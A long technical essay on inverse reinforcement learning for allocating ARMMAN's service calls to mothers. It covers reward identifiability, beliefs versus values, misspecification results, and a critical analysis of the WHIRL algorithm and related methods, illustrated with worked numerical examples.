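The shaped reward gives credit for phoning a woman who isn't listening and none for listening itself, so a planner that maximises it does better while she continues not to listen. Yet under both rewards, calling B when she is not listening is worth 0.39 more than leaving her alone, so even an expert who makes occasional mistakes would behave identically. The two rewards lead to different decisions only when conditions change. If B's husband takes the phone to work and calls stop having any effect, a call is worth nothing under the original reward, but the shaped reward still adds 0.95 for making it.

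Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much freedom this leaves. They assume an expert who chooses by the exponential formula, looking ahead as Rust's bus manager did. Choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function fits both those values and the observed choice probabilities:

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′).

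Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. B has two states and two possible decisions, so her reward function has four numbers. Only two numbers can be estimated from her record, the chance of a call in each state. Of the two remaining degrees of freedom, one is a harmless constant and the other is the shaping in the table. More data does not remove them. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees, but only for one representative reward, which a least-squares rule selects from the compatible ones.

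ARMMAN's model avoids the problem by assuming that rewards depend only on whether a mother is listening. This excludes the shaped reward in the table because, as long as calls have some effect, any potential that differs between the two states makes the reward depend on the call.

But the assumption could be false, because service calls also give women guidance and the manager may value the conversation itself. In the one-week example, where calling B 80% of the time implied a gap of 2.19, a call to B is worth 0.20 × 2.19 = 0.44 to the manager. That value could equally be 0.20 for the expected listening, at a gap of 1, plus 0.24 for the conversation. If B's uplift fell to 0.10, the call would be worth 0.22 on the first account and 0.34 on the second. A call to A is worth 0.30, so the better choice would be A on the first account and B on the second.

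### Watching the expert under other conditions

Cao and colleagues also prove that observing a second setting can remove the ambiguity. If two experts have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, and the settings differ enough, at most one reward function fits both experts' decisions, apart from an added constant. For B, a few weeks with the phone out of the house would be different enough. A manager who values listening would become indifferent to calling her, while one with the shaped reward would keep calling.

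A second setting also helps with the choice sharpness β. The estimate of 2.19 assumed that β was 10. At β = 20, the same 80% gives

20(0.20 r_B − 0.30) = 1.386,

and r_B is about 1.85. But suppose that the manager calls B 80% of the time when B's uplift is 0.20 and 31% of the time when it is 0.10. Leaving A's gap free gives two equations:

β(0.20 r_B − 0.30 r_A) = 1.39 and β(0.10 r_B − 0.30 r_A) = −0.80.

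Subtracting one from the other gives βr_B of about 21.9, so βr_A is about 10. B's gap is about 2.2 times A's whatever β is. This agrees with a theorem by Skalse and Abate that a wrong β does not affect the inferred ranking of policies. Their theorem assumes that the learner knows the expert's whole policy and may rescale the whole reward, while the one-pair calculation fixed A's gap at 1.

The two settings must differ enough to give a precise estimate of βr_B, which is about 22. With 100 decisions in each setting, the standard error is about 3. If B's uplift had fallen only to 0.19, the standard error would be about 34. Cao and colleagues say more generally that the result is stable only if the equations linking the settings are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities do not become large errors in the reward.

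A programme with an end date may supply the variation by itself. Cao and colleagues show that one setting can suffice if the reward stays the same from week to week, the researchers know what the final state is worth, and the expert's actions differ enough in their effects. The expert's decisions then change as the end approaches because less of the future remains. That change can show whether the manager counts the lasting effect of a call, which would put B's gap at 0.79 instead of 2.19. When both mothers are about to leave the programme, there is no lasting effect to count. A manager who looks only one week ahead would still call B 80% of the time, while one who had been counting the lasting effect would drop to about 20%.

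### Values and beliefs

All these calculations assume that the manager knows what a call achieves. Suppose instead that she thinks B's uplift is 0.45, perhaps because she remembers the high-risk mothers who came back after a call and never hears about those who would have come back anyway. With β at 10,

10(0.45 r_B − 0.30) = 1.386,

and r_B is about 0.97. She gives B's listening no extra weight for risk, and calls her because she expects the call to work.

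Now two new mothers enrol. C is at high risk, with an uplift of 0.15, and D is at low risk, with an uplift of 0.30 and a gap of 1. The planner applies B's inferred gap to C.

| Assumption about the manager | Inferred gap for high-risk mothers | Value of calling C | Value of calling D | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows B's uplift, β = 10 | 2.19 | 0.33 | 0.30 | C |
| Knows B's uplift, β = 20 | 1.85 | 0.28 | 0.30 | D |
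| Believes B's uplift is 0.45, β = 10 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.30 | D |

With a gap of 0.97 and the correct uplifts, the planner would call A even in the original pair, contrary to the manager's decision, and this would serve her priorities better than her own choice did.

Her belief may be right, since the planner's figure of 0.20 is also only an estimate. If it is, and the model underestimates uplift for every high-risk mother by the same factor, C's real uplift is 0.34 and C should get the call. A planner with a gap of 2.19 would then choose correctly, because the inflated gap makes up for the low uplift estimate.

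Observing decisions in other settings doesn't necessarily separate beliefs from values, because the choices reveal only the product of the believed uplift and the gap. Suppose the manager always overestimates the uplift for high-risk mothers by a factor of 2.25. When B's uplift falls to 0.10, she believes it is 0.225 and calls B 31% of the time, exactly as a manager with accurate beliefs and a gap of 2.19 would. A belief that failed to change would be detectable, because it would lead to implausible estimates. If she still believed the uplift was 0.45 and kept calling B 80% of the time, the two equations would give B a gap of zero and A a negative gap.

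### Does simplicity help?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the same data, does not work for inferring preferences. They describe a person by a reward function and a planning method that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Observers see only the behaviour, and any reward function fits it if paired with a suitable planning method.

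Some of the combinations that fit are absurd. The manager might value nothing at all and follow her routine regardless. She might value the routine for its own sake and pursue it perfectly. Or she might detest the routine and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Every combination that fits also generates the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and the absurd ones are barely more complex than that. They also prove that simplicity cannot tell a reward from its opposite. Reverse the sign of the manager's reward, add a step to her planning method that reverses it back, and the result is about as simple as before. (The proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short.)

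"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures, but does not prove, that the sensible combination of planner and reward function is more complex than the absurd ones. Its evidence is that human biases are intricate, that people and cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. But intricate biases also make the behaviour itself long to describe, so they don't show that a sensible account would be longer than the shortest one. The same argument might also count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe by putting all of it into the initial conditions, with laws that explain nothing, but physicists do not usually conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

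The result about opposite rewards holds despite this objection, though in practice we can rule out the opposite reward by assuming that the manager is trying to help mothers and does so better than chance. Requiring the reward to depend only on listening rules out valuing a routine for its own sake. But two sensible accounts remain. Either the manager knows that B's uplift is 0.20 and gives high-risk mothers a weight of 2.19, or she thinks that the uplift is 0.45 and weights everyone about equally. Each account has one number to fit, and neither is clearly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion therefore holds for this manager without any theory of computation.

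The extra premises needed to infer rewards from decisions are called normative assumptions, because they state what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. People make them about each other all the time. ARMMAN might assume, for example, that a choice the manager stands by after seeing the trial data reveals her priorities better than one she made in a hurry.

### How wrong the model of the expert may be

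Nobody's decisions follow the exponential formula exactly, so a user needs to know how much error the method tolerates. Skalse and Abate (2022) show that a method that assumes a perfect expert tolerates none. With the exponential formula, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies under any pattern of errors, as long as the expert takes every action some of the time and, in every state, takes the best actions most often.

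The manager who believes in an uplift of 0.45 is outside the limit. She usually calls B, even though by her own weights a call to B is really worth 0.19 and a call to A is worth 0.30.

Staying inside it does not guarantee the right choice for new mothers. Suppose a manager has accurate beliefs and a true gap of 1.6 for B, but makes the wrong choice one time in five, however close the decision is. She calls B 80% of the time, and the formula again gives a gap of 2.19. B is a better choice than A under both gaps. But for C and D, the inferred gap favours C, by 0.33 to 0.30, while the true gap favours D, by 0.30 to 0.24. Skalse and Abate note that, under any of the standard models, an inferred reward may no longer have the right optimal policies if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

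Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward very different from the true one. In 2022 they had presumed that a small error would do only slight harm. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. With a slightly wrong discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more, which they describe as nearly unrelated. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities. Tiny errors in the observed policy can do even more damage. Two opposite rewards can each leave an expert close to indifferent, so a small error can lead to inferring the opposite of the true reward.

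These are worst cases over all possible rewards. The proof for the discount factor relies on potential shaping, which cancels out only if the learner uses the right discount factor. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may remove such cases, provided the true reward is still allowed. In the running example, with one gap per mother, small errors have little effect. If the manager counts lasting effects, changing the assumed discount factor from 0.90 to 0.89 raises B's gap from 0.79 to 0.81. In the one-week version, raising the estimate of B's uplift from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers the gap from 2.19 to 2.09. Larger mistakes, such as assuming the wrong planning horizon or mistaking a belief of 0.45 for one of 0.20, have a large effect.

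A researcher can also be wrong about which options the expert had. If A's phone is off during working hours and the manager knows it, her failure to call A is not evidence about A's gap. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Freedman and co-authors in which this mistake is sometimes catastrophic. They also review attempts to model people more realistically, since people may discount the near future too steeply or dislike risk. One group found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce them. Another tried to learn the model of the expert from data and met serious practical difficulties.

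### Narrowing the possibilities

The simplest way to learn the manager's beliefs is to ask her how many of 100 women like B would be listening next week with a call, and how many without one. If she answers 55 and 10, her believed uplift is 0.45, and 0.97 is the gap to use. ARMMAN could also print the estimated uplift beside each name on her list, so that she and the planner work from the same figures. However, she may not trust those figures, and people's stated beliefs don't always guide their decisions. Randomised trials can then check whether her estimate or the planner's is right about the effect of calls on high-risk mothers, which would be worth knowing anyway.

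Adding more managers is of limited help. The theorem about two settings requires experts who share one reward, but managers in two districts may well have different priorities. If they all overestimate the same mothers, pooling their decisions makes the estimated reward more precise without correcting the error.

Where researchers can choose the settings, Villin and colleagues show what a good choice is worth. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the exponential formula correctly, with a known β, in every setting. After an initial phase that tries each setting in turn, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of these settings is at most on the order of

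d⋆d_U ÷ (nm),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of rounds and m the number of demonstrations in each, up to a limit. d_U counts the independent directions of the reward that the settings can reveal between them, and d⋆ is a similar count that allows for noise. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore roughly halves the bound, and the number of settings affects only the length of the initial phase. In a setting outside the original set, there is a further error that no number of demonstrations can reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the observed settings reveals.

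The test used simulated experts on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then evaluated by its worst loss over 1,000 new settings. The training settings either all differed from each other by about the same amount or were an uneven mix.

| How the method learned | Worst loss, equally different settings | Worst loss, uneven mix |
|---|---|---|
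| Reward, settings chosen actively from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, each setting in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one fixed setting | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the decisions, one fixed setting | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The last two rows complicate the usual argument for inferring rewards instead of copying decisions. A reward learned in a single setting did worse in new settings than copying the expert's decisions. Inferring rewards did better only when the learner had seen the expert in several settings.

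In another test, the method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These were informative because the expert wandered at random, which showed that the other squares were all worth the same. Watching the manager when B's phone is out of the house works the same way. But the simulated experts always knew how their setting worked, so the tests did not cover mistaken beliefs. Villin and colleagues do prove that an imperfect expert adds an error proportional to the value that the expert's own decisions lose.

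When the ambiguity remains, a planner can keep several rewards instead of one. Villin and colleagues mention recent methods that select a reward that is robust across all the compatible ones. With the three candidate gaps of 0.97, 1.85 and 2.19, the planner could choose the call with the smallest worst-case loss. Between C and D, that loss is 0.15 for calling C and 0.03 for calling D, so the planner would call D. Between A and B, it is 0.14 for calling A and 0.11 for calling B, so the planner would call B.

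All three gaps favour a high-risk mother over a low-risk mother with an uplift of 0.30 if the high-risk mother's uplift is above 0.31, and none does if it is below 0.14. Between those values, which mother is favoured depends on what the manager believes and how sharp her choices are, so ARMMAN should use her time to ask about these pairs.

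## Learning rewards for thousands of recipients: the WHIRL algorithm and its simulation tests

A manager can answer questions about a few dozen pairs of mothers, but ARMMAN has to rank thousands for its call list. Jain and colleagues presented WHIRL (short for Whittle-IRL), an algorithm for that scale, at a conference in Kyoto in November 2024. It takes one instruction about groups of mothers and returns separate rewards for each mother. The evidence for it comes from simulations, some based on ten weeks of ARMMAN's records.

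### Fitting rewards through the Whittle index

WHIRL scores each mother separately, so it avoids the joint states that make ordinary IRL unusable for more than a handful of recipients. It takes as input a set of expert trajectories and the transition probabilities, which it treats as known.

1. Set every mother's rewards to zero.
2. Compute her Whittle index in each state from her current rewards and her transition probabilities.
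3. Turn the indices into a probability of a call for each mother in each week.
4. Compute how likely the expert's calls are under these probabilities.
5. Work out how a small change in each reward would affect that likelihood, and move the rewards in the direction that raises it.
6. Repeat from step 2. Jain and colleagues found that the rewards settled after 30 rounds.

Step 3 uses the soft version of "pick the top K" with which Wang and colleagues trained ARMMAN's prediction model. They treat the choice as a transport problem, in which N mothers must go to K places on the call list or N − K places off it at the lowest cost. An extra term then favours splitting each mother's probability between the two. With the usual entropy term, the probability that mother i gets a call works out at

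πᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(Wᵢ − c) ÷ t)).

Here Wᵢ is mother i's index, c is the cut-off at which the probabilities add up to K, and t sets how soft the selection is. As t shrinks, the rule approaches the strict one. With two mothers, one call and t = 0.05, it is the exponential formula from the earlier examples with β = 10. Jain and colleagues see the softness as an advantage in itself, because human planners are not perfectly consistent. They got their best results close to the strict end, at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (strict) to 1 (random).

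The score in step 4 is the log-likelihood

L = Σ ln P(aᵢₕ | sₕ),

summed over trajectories, weeks h and mothers i. P is πᵢ if the expert called the mother that week and 1 − πᵢ if not. The full probability of a trajectory would also include the chances that mothers move between states, but these don't depend on the rewards, so WHIRL leaves them out.

Step 5 is an application of the chain rule:

dL/dR = dL/dπ × dπ/dW × dW/dR.

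The first factor measures how the score responds to the call probabilities. It is 1/πᵢ for a mother the expert called and −1/(1 − πᵢ) for one the expert did not call. The second factor measures how the probabilities respond to the indices. If B's index rises, her probability rises and every other mother's falls slightly, because the probabilities must sum to K. The mothers affect each other only through this factor. The third factor measures how each index responds to the rewards, and a mother's index depends only on her own rewards.

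For B, the third factor comes from three equations. Let λ be her index when she is not listening. At that subsidy, calling and not calling are equally good in state 0, which gives two equations, and in state 1 not calling is better, which gives one more:

V(0) = λ + R(0) + γ[p₀(0)V(1) + (1 − p₀(0))V(0)]

V(0) = R(0) + γ[p₁(0)V(1) + (1 − p₁(0))V(0)]

V(1) = λ + R(1) + γ[p₀(1)V(1) + (1 − p₀(1))V(0)]

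The equations are linear in the three unknowns, λ, V(0) and V(1). Solving for λ gives the formula from the first section, which for B at a discount factor of 0.9 is λ = 0.64 × [R(1) − R(0)]. Her index therefore rises by 0.64 for each unit added to R(1) and falls by 0.64 for each unit added to R(0). Wang and colleagues differentiated such a system with respect to the transition probabilities. WHIRL keeps the probabilities fixed and differentiates with respect to the rewards. This is easier because the rewards enter the equations only as added constants.

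For N mothers with M states each, Jain and colleagues estimate that a step takes on the order of N × M^ω operations, where ω, about 2.37, is the exponent of the fastest known method of inverting a matrix. Wang and colleagues count one more factor of M for nearly the same calculation, because each state needs its own index, but the difference hardly matters with two states. Doubling the number of mothers doubles the time, whereas the time for methods that use joint states grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues timed their version with up to 1,000 arms and found that the time per step rose linearly, while the earlier methods they compared it with would not run with 30.

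### The two mothers once more

In the earlier example, a manager who looks one week ahead calls B 80% of the time and A 20% when neither is listening. With A's gap fixed at 1 and β at 10, B's gap was 2.19. WHIRL instead starts both gaps at zero and adjusts them by following the gradient. In the table, each gap is a single number that moves by a tenth of the gradient of the average log-likelihood per decision.

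| Step | A's gap | B's gap | Chance of calling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 2 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 66% |
| 3 | −0.19 | 0.13 | 70% |
| End | −0.32 | 0.21 | 80% |

The fit is perfect, but it implies that A's listening is bad, which nothing in the decisions supports. Many pairs of gaps reproduce the 80%, and the pair the optimiser finds depends on where it starts and the route it takes from there. Jain and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimiser that evens out step sizes across parameters. On this example, it would end at −0.28 and 0.28 instead.

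The published WHIRL pseudocode contains no step to keep the gaps positive. This may do no harm while the transition probabilities stay the same, because the call list needs only the ranking. But it can matter if, for example, A's uplift rises from 0.30 to 0.50. With gaps of 1 for A and 2.19 for B, A's index is then 0.50 and B's is 0.44, so A gets the call. If A's gap is −0.32 instead, her index falls from −0.10 to −0.16, so she ranks lower the more a call would help her. One reason to learn a reward instead of copying the decisions was that it should still work when the effect of calls changes, and an unconstrained fit can lose that advantage. A programme could restore it by requiring every gap to be at least zero and fixing the average gap at 1.

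### Expert trajectories made from a directive

Ordinary IRL starts from a record of an expert's decisions. ARMMAN has no such record at the scale WHIRL needs, because nobody allocates calls by hand among thousands of mothers each week. The 2021 call lists came from the planner that used the fixed reward, whose priorities are in dispute.

Jain and colleagues therefore ask the manager of the service calls only for a directive of the form "move calls from this group to that group". She gives it after looking at summary statistics that show which kinds of mothers have been getting calls. She can define the groups by fixed characteristics, such as income, education or language, or by things that change, such as a mother's current state or the time since her last call. A second algorithm then turns the directive into expert trajectories by editing the past record.

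1. For each week, list the mothers in the source group who got a call and the mothers in the target group who did not.
2. Take a call away from a random mother on the first list and give it to a mother on the second.
3. Continue until one of the lists runs out, then go to the next week.

If 50 of one week's 71 calls went to low-risk mothers and the directive is to favour high-risk ones, all 71 calls in the edited week can go to high-risk mothers. Because the draw is random, each run of the procedure produces a different edited record, and WHIRL can train on many of them.

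Jain and colleagues prove that the procedure has maximum entropy, meaning that every permitted way of moving the calls is equally likely. The pseudocode doesn't quite match the proof. It computes a selection probability that it never uses, and it goes through the target group in list order, which, read literally, would favour mothers at the top of the list. The text makes clear that every target mother is meant to have the same chance.

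Editing the record is a clever way around the shortage of demonstrations, but it changes what the learned reward means. A reward inferred from a manager's decisions estimates her priorities, whereas WHIRL's reward is chosen to make an edited record likely. Much of that record comes from the editing procedure rather than from her decisions.

The instruction "Move calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers" does not specify the size of the shift or how much more a high-risk mother's listening is worth. The procedure moves calls until a list runs out, so a manager who wanted a modest shift gets the same training data as one who wanted a complete switch, unless she narrows the groups.

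Within the target group, the random draw ignores uplift. Suppose two high-risk mothers have uplifts of 0.30 and 0.10 and get calls equally often in the edited records. To reproduce this, WHIRL has to give them equal indices. Since the index is uplift times gap, the second mother needs a gap three times as large as the first mother's. Her gap is inflated to cancel the uplift estimate, not because anyone at ARMMAN thinks a mother's listening is worth more when calls do less for her. The planner will use that estimate again when it draws up the next list.

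The procedure also changes who got the call but leaves the mothers' states as they were, so the edited record is not a possible history. For example, a low-risk mother who resumed listening after a real call still resumes in the edited record, even though her call has been removed. The likelihood doesn't include transitions, so this doesn't bias the fit directly, but it means WHIRL learns only from situations that arose under the old call lists.

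However, some of the difficulties in the last section disappear, because an edited record doesn't reflect mistaken beliefs about uplift or hurried choices. The manager's beliefs may still have shaped the directive. She may want calls for high-risk mothers because their listening matters more or because she expects the calls to work better, and the directive would be the same for either reason.

### Recovering a known reward

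Jain and colleagues first tested the fitting on artificial problems in which they knew the true reward. They drew rewards and transition probabilities at random, requiring that a call always help, and simulated an expert who chose by the soft index rule. WHIRL received the expert's decisions and the transition probabilities. They measured success by the average difference between the expert's call probabilities and those implied by the learned rewards.

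The comparison with other methods had to use a tiny problem, with two arms of two states each, one call per step and three steps per trajectory. Results were averaged over 64 runs. As the number of trajectories grew, WHIRL came significantly closer to the expert than maximum entropy IRL and the fast Bayesian method did. All three did slightly worse after five trajectories, which Jain and colleagues attribute to overfitting. This decline disappeared when the trajectories were longer.

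The test favored WHIRL because the simulated expert followed exactly the rule that WHIRL assumes, with the same soft selection, while the other two methods assume different rules. A real manager follows none of these rules. The test usefully shows that WHIRL can recover a policy when its assumptions are true, but it can't show how the three methods would compare on a human expert. It also doesn't show that the learned rewards are right, because the measure compares call probabilities, and very different gaps can lead to the same probabilities, as in the two-mothers example.

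The tests on larger problems had no baseline for comparison. WHIRL learned rewards that produced a policy close to the expert's with 50, 100 and 200 arms, using 20 calls per step, ten steps and only three trajectories. These tests are closer to ARMMAN's situation, but they still had far more data per recipient than the charity's records contain.

| Data | Recipients | Calls in the training data | Calls per recipient |
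|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50 | 600 | 12 |
| Simulated | 100 | 600 | 6 |
| Simulated | 200 | 600 | 3 |
| ARMMAN, 2021 | 2,127 | about 710 | 0.33 |

Rerunning the editing procedure gives WHIRL more calls to learn from, but the extra versions are new random draws from the same 710 calls and the same directive.

### The Mumbai records

The real data cover 2,127 mothers in Mumbai over ten weeks of 2021, with 71 calls a week. They include 13 characteristics for each mother, among them income, education, language, stage of pregnancy and earlier miscarriages. Jain and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by clustering the mothers' listening patterns over the same ten weeks.

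WHIRL is part of a loop with the call manager. She sees who has been getting calls and gives a directive, and WHIRL learns new rewards from the edited record. A simulation then shows her how calls and listening would differ under the old and new rewards. If she approves, ARMMAN would use the new rewards to plan the following weeks for the same mothers. Otherwise, she revises the directive. The simulation matters because the directive doesn't specify the size of the shift, and a manager who has no opinion on whether a gap should be 1.6 or 3 may well have one on a list that sends nine in ten calls to high-risk mothers.

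The first directive addressed the complaint about risk by moving calls from mothers with a risk score of 0 or 1 to those with a score of 2 or 3. In the edited record, most of the low-risk mothers' calls went to high-risk mothers, and the policy using the learned rewards followed the same pattern in simulation.

In a second case, the model had eight states per mother instead of two, enough to record, for example, whether she listened in each of the last three weeks. By the formula above, a step then takes about 27 times as much computation, which is still manageable. More detailed states also let the reward represent more preferences. With two states, no choice of reward differences could represent a manager's wish to share calls between A and B. If the state also recorded how recently a mother had been called, the reward could depend on that too. With eight states, however, each mother has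 seven reward differences to learn instead of one.

Jain and colleagues then tested a table of directives. The calls shifted a great deal from one group to another, while total listening in most cases changed by about 1% or less. With so few calls, total listening could hardly have changed by more, so the small change doesn't show that following a manager's priorities does little harm. If each of the 71 calls had an uplift of 0.30, they would add 21 listeners the next week, or 1% of the 2,127 mothers. Making all the calls to mothers with an uplift of 0.20 instead would lose a third of that benefit, but the share of mothers listening would fall by only a third of a percentage point. Effects that last would add to both figures. In ARMMAN's first trial, the whole difference between the index list and no calls was a little over one percentage point, averaged over seven weeks. A change of 1% in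 total listening can therefore be a large part of everything the calls achieve, and it should be compared with the listening that the calls add rather than with all listening.

### A reward written by hand

Jain and colleagues also tried to express the risk priority without learning rewards. In that test, mentioned earlier, low-risk mothers have a reward of 0.3 in both states, so the gap is zero.

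This moved the calls to the right group but spread them unevenly. Of the 597 high-risk mothers, 388 never got a call, compared with only 7 under WHIRL's rewards. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that hand-designed rewards can be even more unfair than the original ones.

The hand-written reward gave all high-risk mothers the same gap, so the planner ranked them by uplift and the lasting effect of a call. It kept choosing the mothers at the top of that ranking, as index rules generally do. A count of mothers without calls can't show whether the 388 would have gained much from one.

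WHIRL's even spread of calls among high-risk mothers probably comes mostly from the random draw. The directive was to move calls to these mothers from another risk group, and it did not specify how to share the calls among them. Because the draw is random, each high-risk mother who could receive a moved call gets about the same number over many edited records. WHIRL then learns reward gaps that cancel the differences in uplift between these mothers.

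If a lottery gave 71 of the 597 high-risk mothers a call each week, about 168 would still not have had one after ten weeks, and it would take about 35 weeks to bring that number down to 7. A single edited record of ten weeks would therefore contain many high-risk mothers without a call, and the calls would be spread evenly only on average, over many versions. If the figure of 7 refers to one simulated run of ten weeks, WHIRL spread the calls more evenly than a lottery would. That is possible when a mother's index drops once she resumes listening and the next mother moves up. If the figure covers a longer period or several runs together, a lottery would have done as well.

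A programme could separate the two influences by giving each moved call to the high-risk mother with the highest index under the old reward, rather than to a random one, and training WHIRL on the result. If several hundred mothers then received no calls, the evenness came from the random choice of mothers. Jain and colleagues have published their code, so the experiment would need little beyond the data.

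The comparison also favors WHIRL, because it sets a reward learned from evenly spread calls against a very blunt hand-written one. A manager who wants to put high-risk mothers first and share calls among them could do both without IRL, for instance by rotating through the high-risk group or by setting a minimum number of calls per mother, as Li and Varakantham do. She could also apply the editing procedure directly to each week's new list. WHIRL would have to show some other advantage over these methods, such as more listening for the same distribution of calls.

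As in the ten-week example, sharing calls evenly lowers total listening. ARMMAN may think this is worthwhile, but it should make that decision itself.

### More rewards than calls

WHIRL learns a separate gap for each of 2,127 mothers, but the original record contains only about 710 calls over the ten weeks. Even if no mother was called twice, about 1,417 of them got no call.

For a mother without a call, the record shows only that she ranked below the cut-off each week. Lowering her gap always raises the likelihood slightly, so the gap has no best value, and the one WHIRL reports depends on when the algorithm stops. The same is true of a low-risk mother if the edit removes all her calls in every version. Adam makes the problem worse because it changes a reward about as fast on weak evidence as on strong evidence, provided the evidence keeps pointing the same way. With the published settings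 (a step size of 0.01 and 30 rounds) and one update per round, no reward can move much further than 0.3 from zero. This keeps the gaps from growing without limit, but the number of steps is a poor basis for deciding how much a mother's listening is worth.

The usual remedy is to let mothers share parameters. With one gap for each of the four risk scores, WHIRL would estimate four numbers from the 710 calls, and only their three ratios would matter for ranking. Unlike individual gaps, shared gaps would also apply to a mother who enrols next week. They could no longer cancel the differences in uplift within a group, so the planner would again concentrate calls on the mothers who respond best. A manager who objected to this would have to say so, and ARMMAN would then know that avoiding it is one of her priorities.

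Individual gaps are even harder to justify at the programme's full size. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits*, a 2025 work on allocation when each recipient can get help only once, describes 200,000 mothers enrolled at any one time and staff for 1,000 live calls a week. At that rate a mother gets at most one service call, and nobody could infer a personal reward from so short a record. Concentration would also take another form, because the planner can't keep calling the same 200 mothers and must instead choose who gets a single call before leaving the programme.

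A further weakness is that every stage uses the same estimated model. WHIRL uses the transition probabilities to learn the rewards, the planner uses them to make the list, and the simulation uses them to predict what the list will achieve. If the model estimates the uplift of high-risk mothers at 0.20 when it is really 0.10, the simulation will predict that moving a call from A to B reduces the expected number of listeners by 0.10. The real reduction is 0.20, but the manager will approve the change based on the lower figure. Only calls to real mothers could expose the error. In a trial, ARMMAN could randomise mothers between the old and new lists and compare listening within each risk group, though this would not show whether the new distribution is better.

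### After WHIRL

No such trial has followed so far. In July 2025, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote that ARMMAN's deployed model had mainly optimised listening up to then. In their 2026 retrospective, Verma and colleagues still give the reward as R(s) = s. They do not cite WHIRL, although two of them, Aparna Taneja and Milind Tambe, helped create it. They mention language models as a way for users to steer the call lists. Language models also feature in *VORTEX* (2025), *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

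A parallel line of work asks experts to compare outcomes. Xiong, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *DOPL*, consider a planner who never sees a reward and learns only which of two recipients is in the preferable state. They assume that recipient m in her current state beats recipient n with probability

exp(r_m) ÷ [exp(r_m) + exp(r_n)],

where r_m and r_n are the rewards of those states. The formula can be inverted, as with the manager's choices between A and B. If she prefers "B is listening" to "A is listening" 70% of the time, the first is worth ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, more than the second. Their algorithm does not estimate rewards in a separate step. It chooses a reference recipient in a reference state, expresses everybody else's value relative to it, and computes a priority index from those values.

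The method is attractive for a call programme because experts only have to judge which of two situations is better, which they can do without any view on what a call would achieve. Their answers therefore don't mix values with beliefs about uplift in the way that decisions about calls do. The method also works out some comparisons from others, so it needs only K − 1 answers per step, which would be 70 a week for ARMMAN's 71 calls.

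Xiong and colleagues prove that the planner's total shortfall, compared with an index policy that knows the rewards, grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average shortfall per week shrinks towards zero. But their model differs from ARMMAN's in important ways. It learns the transition probabilities by trial and error, and for a charity each trial uses a call that might have gone to someone else. In its basic form, only recipients who get help earn a reward, whereas ARMMAN also counts the listening of mothers it did not call. And since all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of a preference can never exceed 73% under the model's formula. The model would need a wider range of rewards to represent a manager who always puts a high-risk mother's listening first.

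## What records of real expert decisions have shown

WHIRL had to learn from an edited call list because no manager had allocated thousands of calls by hand. In other fields, people have made such decisions for years and left records. The United States has a national registry of liver transplants, hospitals store the treatments that intensive-care patients receive, and St. Louis has eight years of caseworkers' decisions about homeless households. Researchers have used all three to study what the decision-makers prioritized. The experts in these records made mistakes and changed their minds, and nobody knows their true rewards.

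### Priorities that change over time

Most of the methods described so far assume the expert's reward stays the same. Suppose the manager calls B in 80% of weeks until June and in 40% afterwards, because a new clinic has opened in B's district. With β at 10, B's gap is 2.19 before June and 1.30 after it. If the two periods are equally long, a single fit to both gives a rate of 60% and a gap of 1.70, which doesn't match the manager's view in either period. A planner using that gap would keep calling B after she had come to prefer A.

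*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) lets the weights change over time. Each time a liver becomes available, the model scores every candidate by a weighted sum of features, and the exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities of being chosen. The weights change by a small random step from one liver to the next, and the method searches for plausible paths they could have followed.

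1. Guess the weights for every decision.
2. Draw a path through these guesses, preferring small steps.
3. For each decision, propose new weights near the path. Keep them if they make the recorded choice more likely, and otherwise keep them only some of the time.
4. Repeat from step 2, and average the paths.

The model treats the allocation of each liver as a separate problem, so the decision-maker does not need to look ahead. Hüyük and colleagues justify this by noting that new organs arrive independently of earlier allocations. But earlier allocations do affect who is waiting, because a patient who is passed over stays on the list and may be sicker when the next liver arrives.

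They first tested the method on simulated decision-makers with known weights that chose among real patients. The table gives the average error, measured as the sum of the absolute errors in the eight weights.

| Method | Weights never change | One sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume equal weights | 0.477 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Fit one set of weights | 0.252 | 0.262 | 0.165 |
| Fit five periods separately | 0.294 | 0.333 | 0.289 |
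| Fit ten periods separately | 0.424 | 0.398 | 0.386 |
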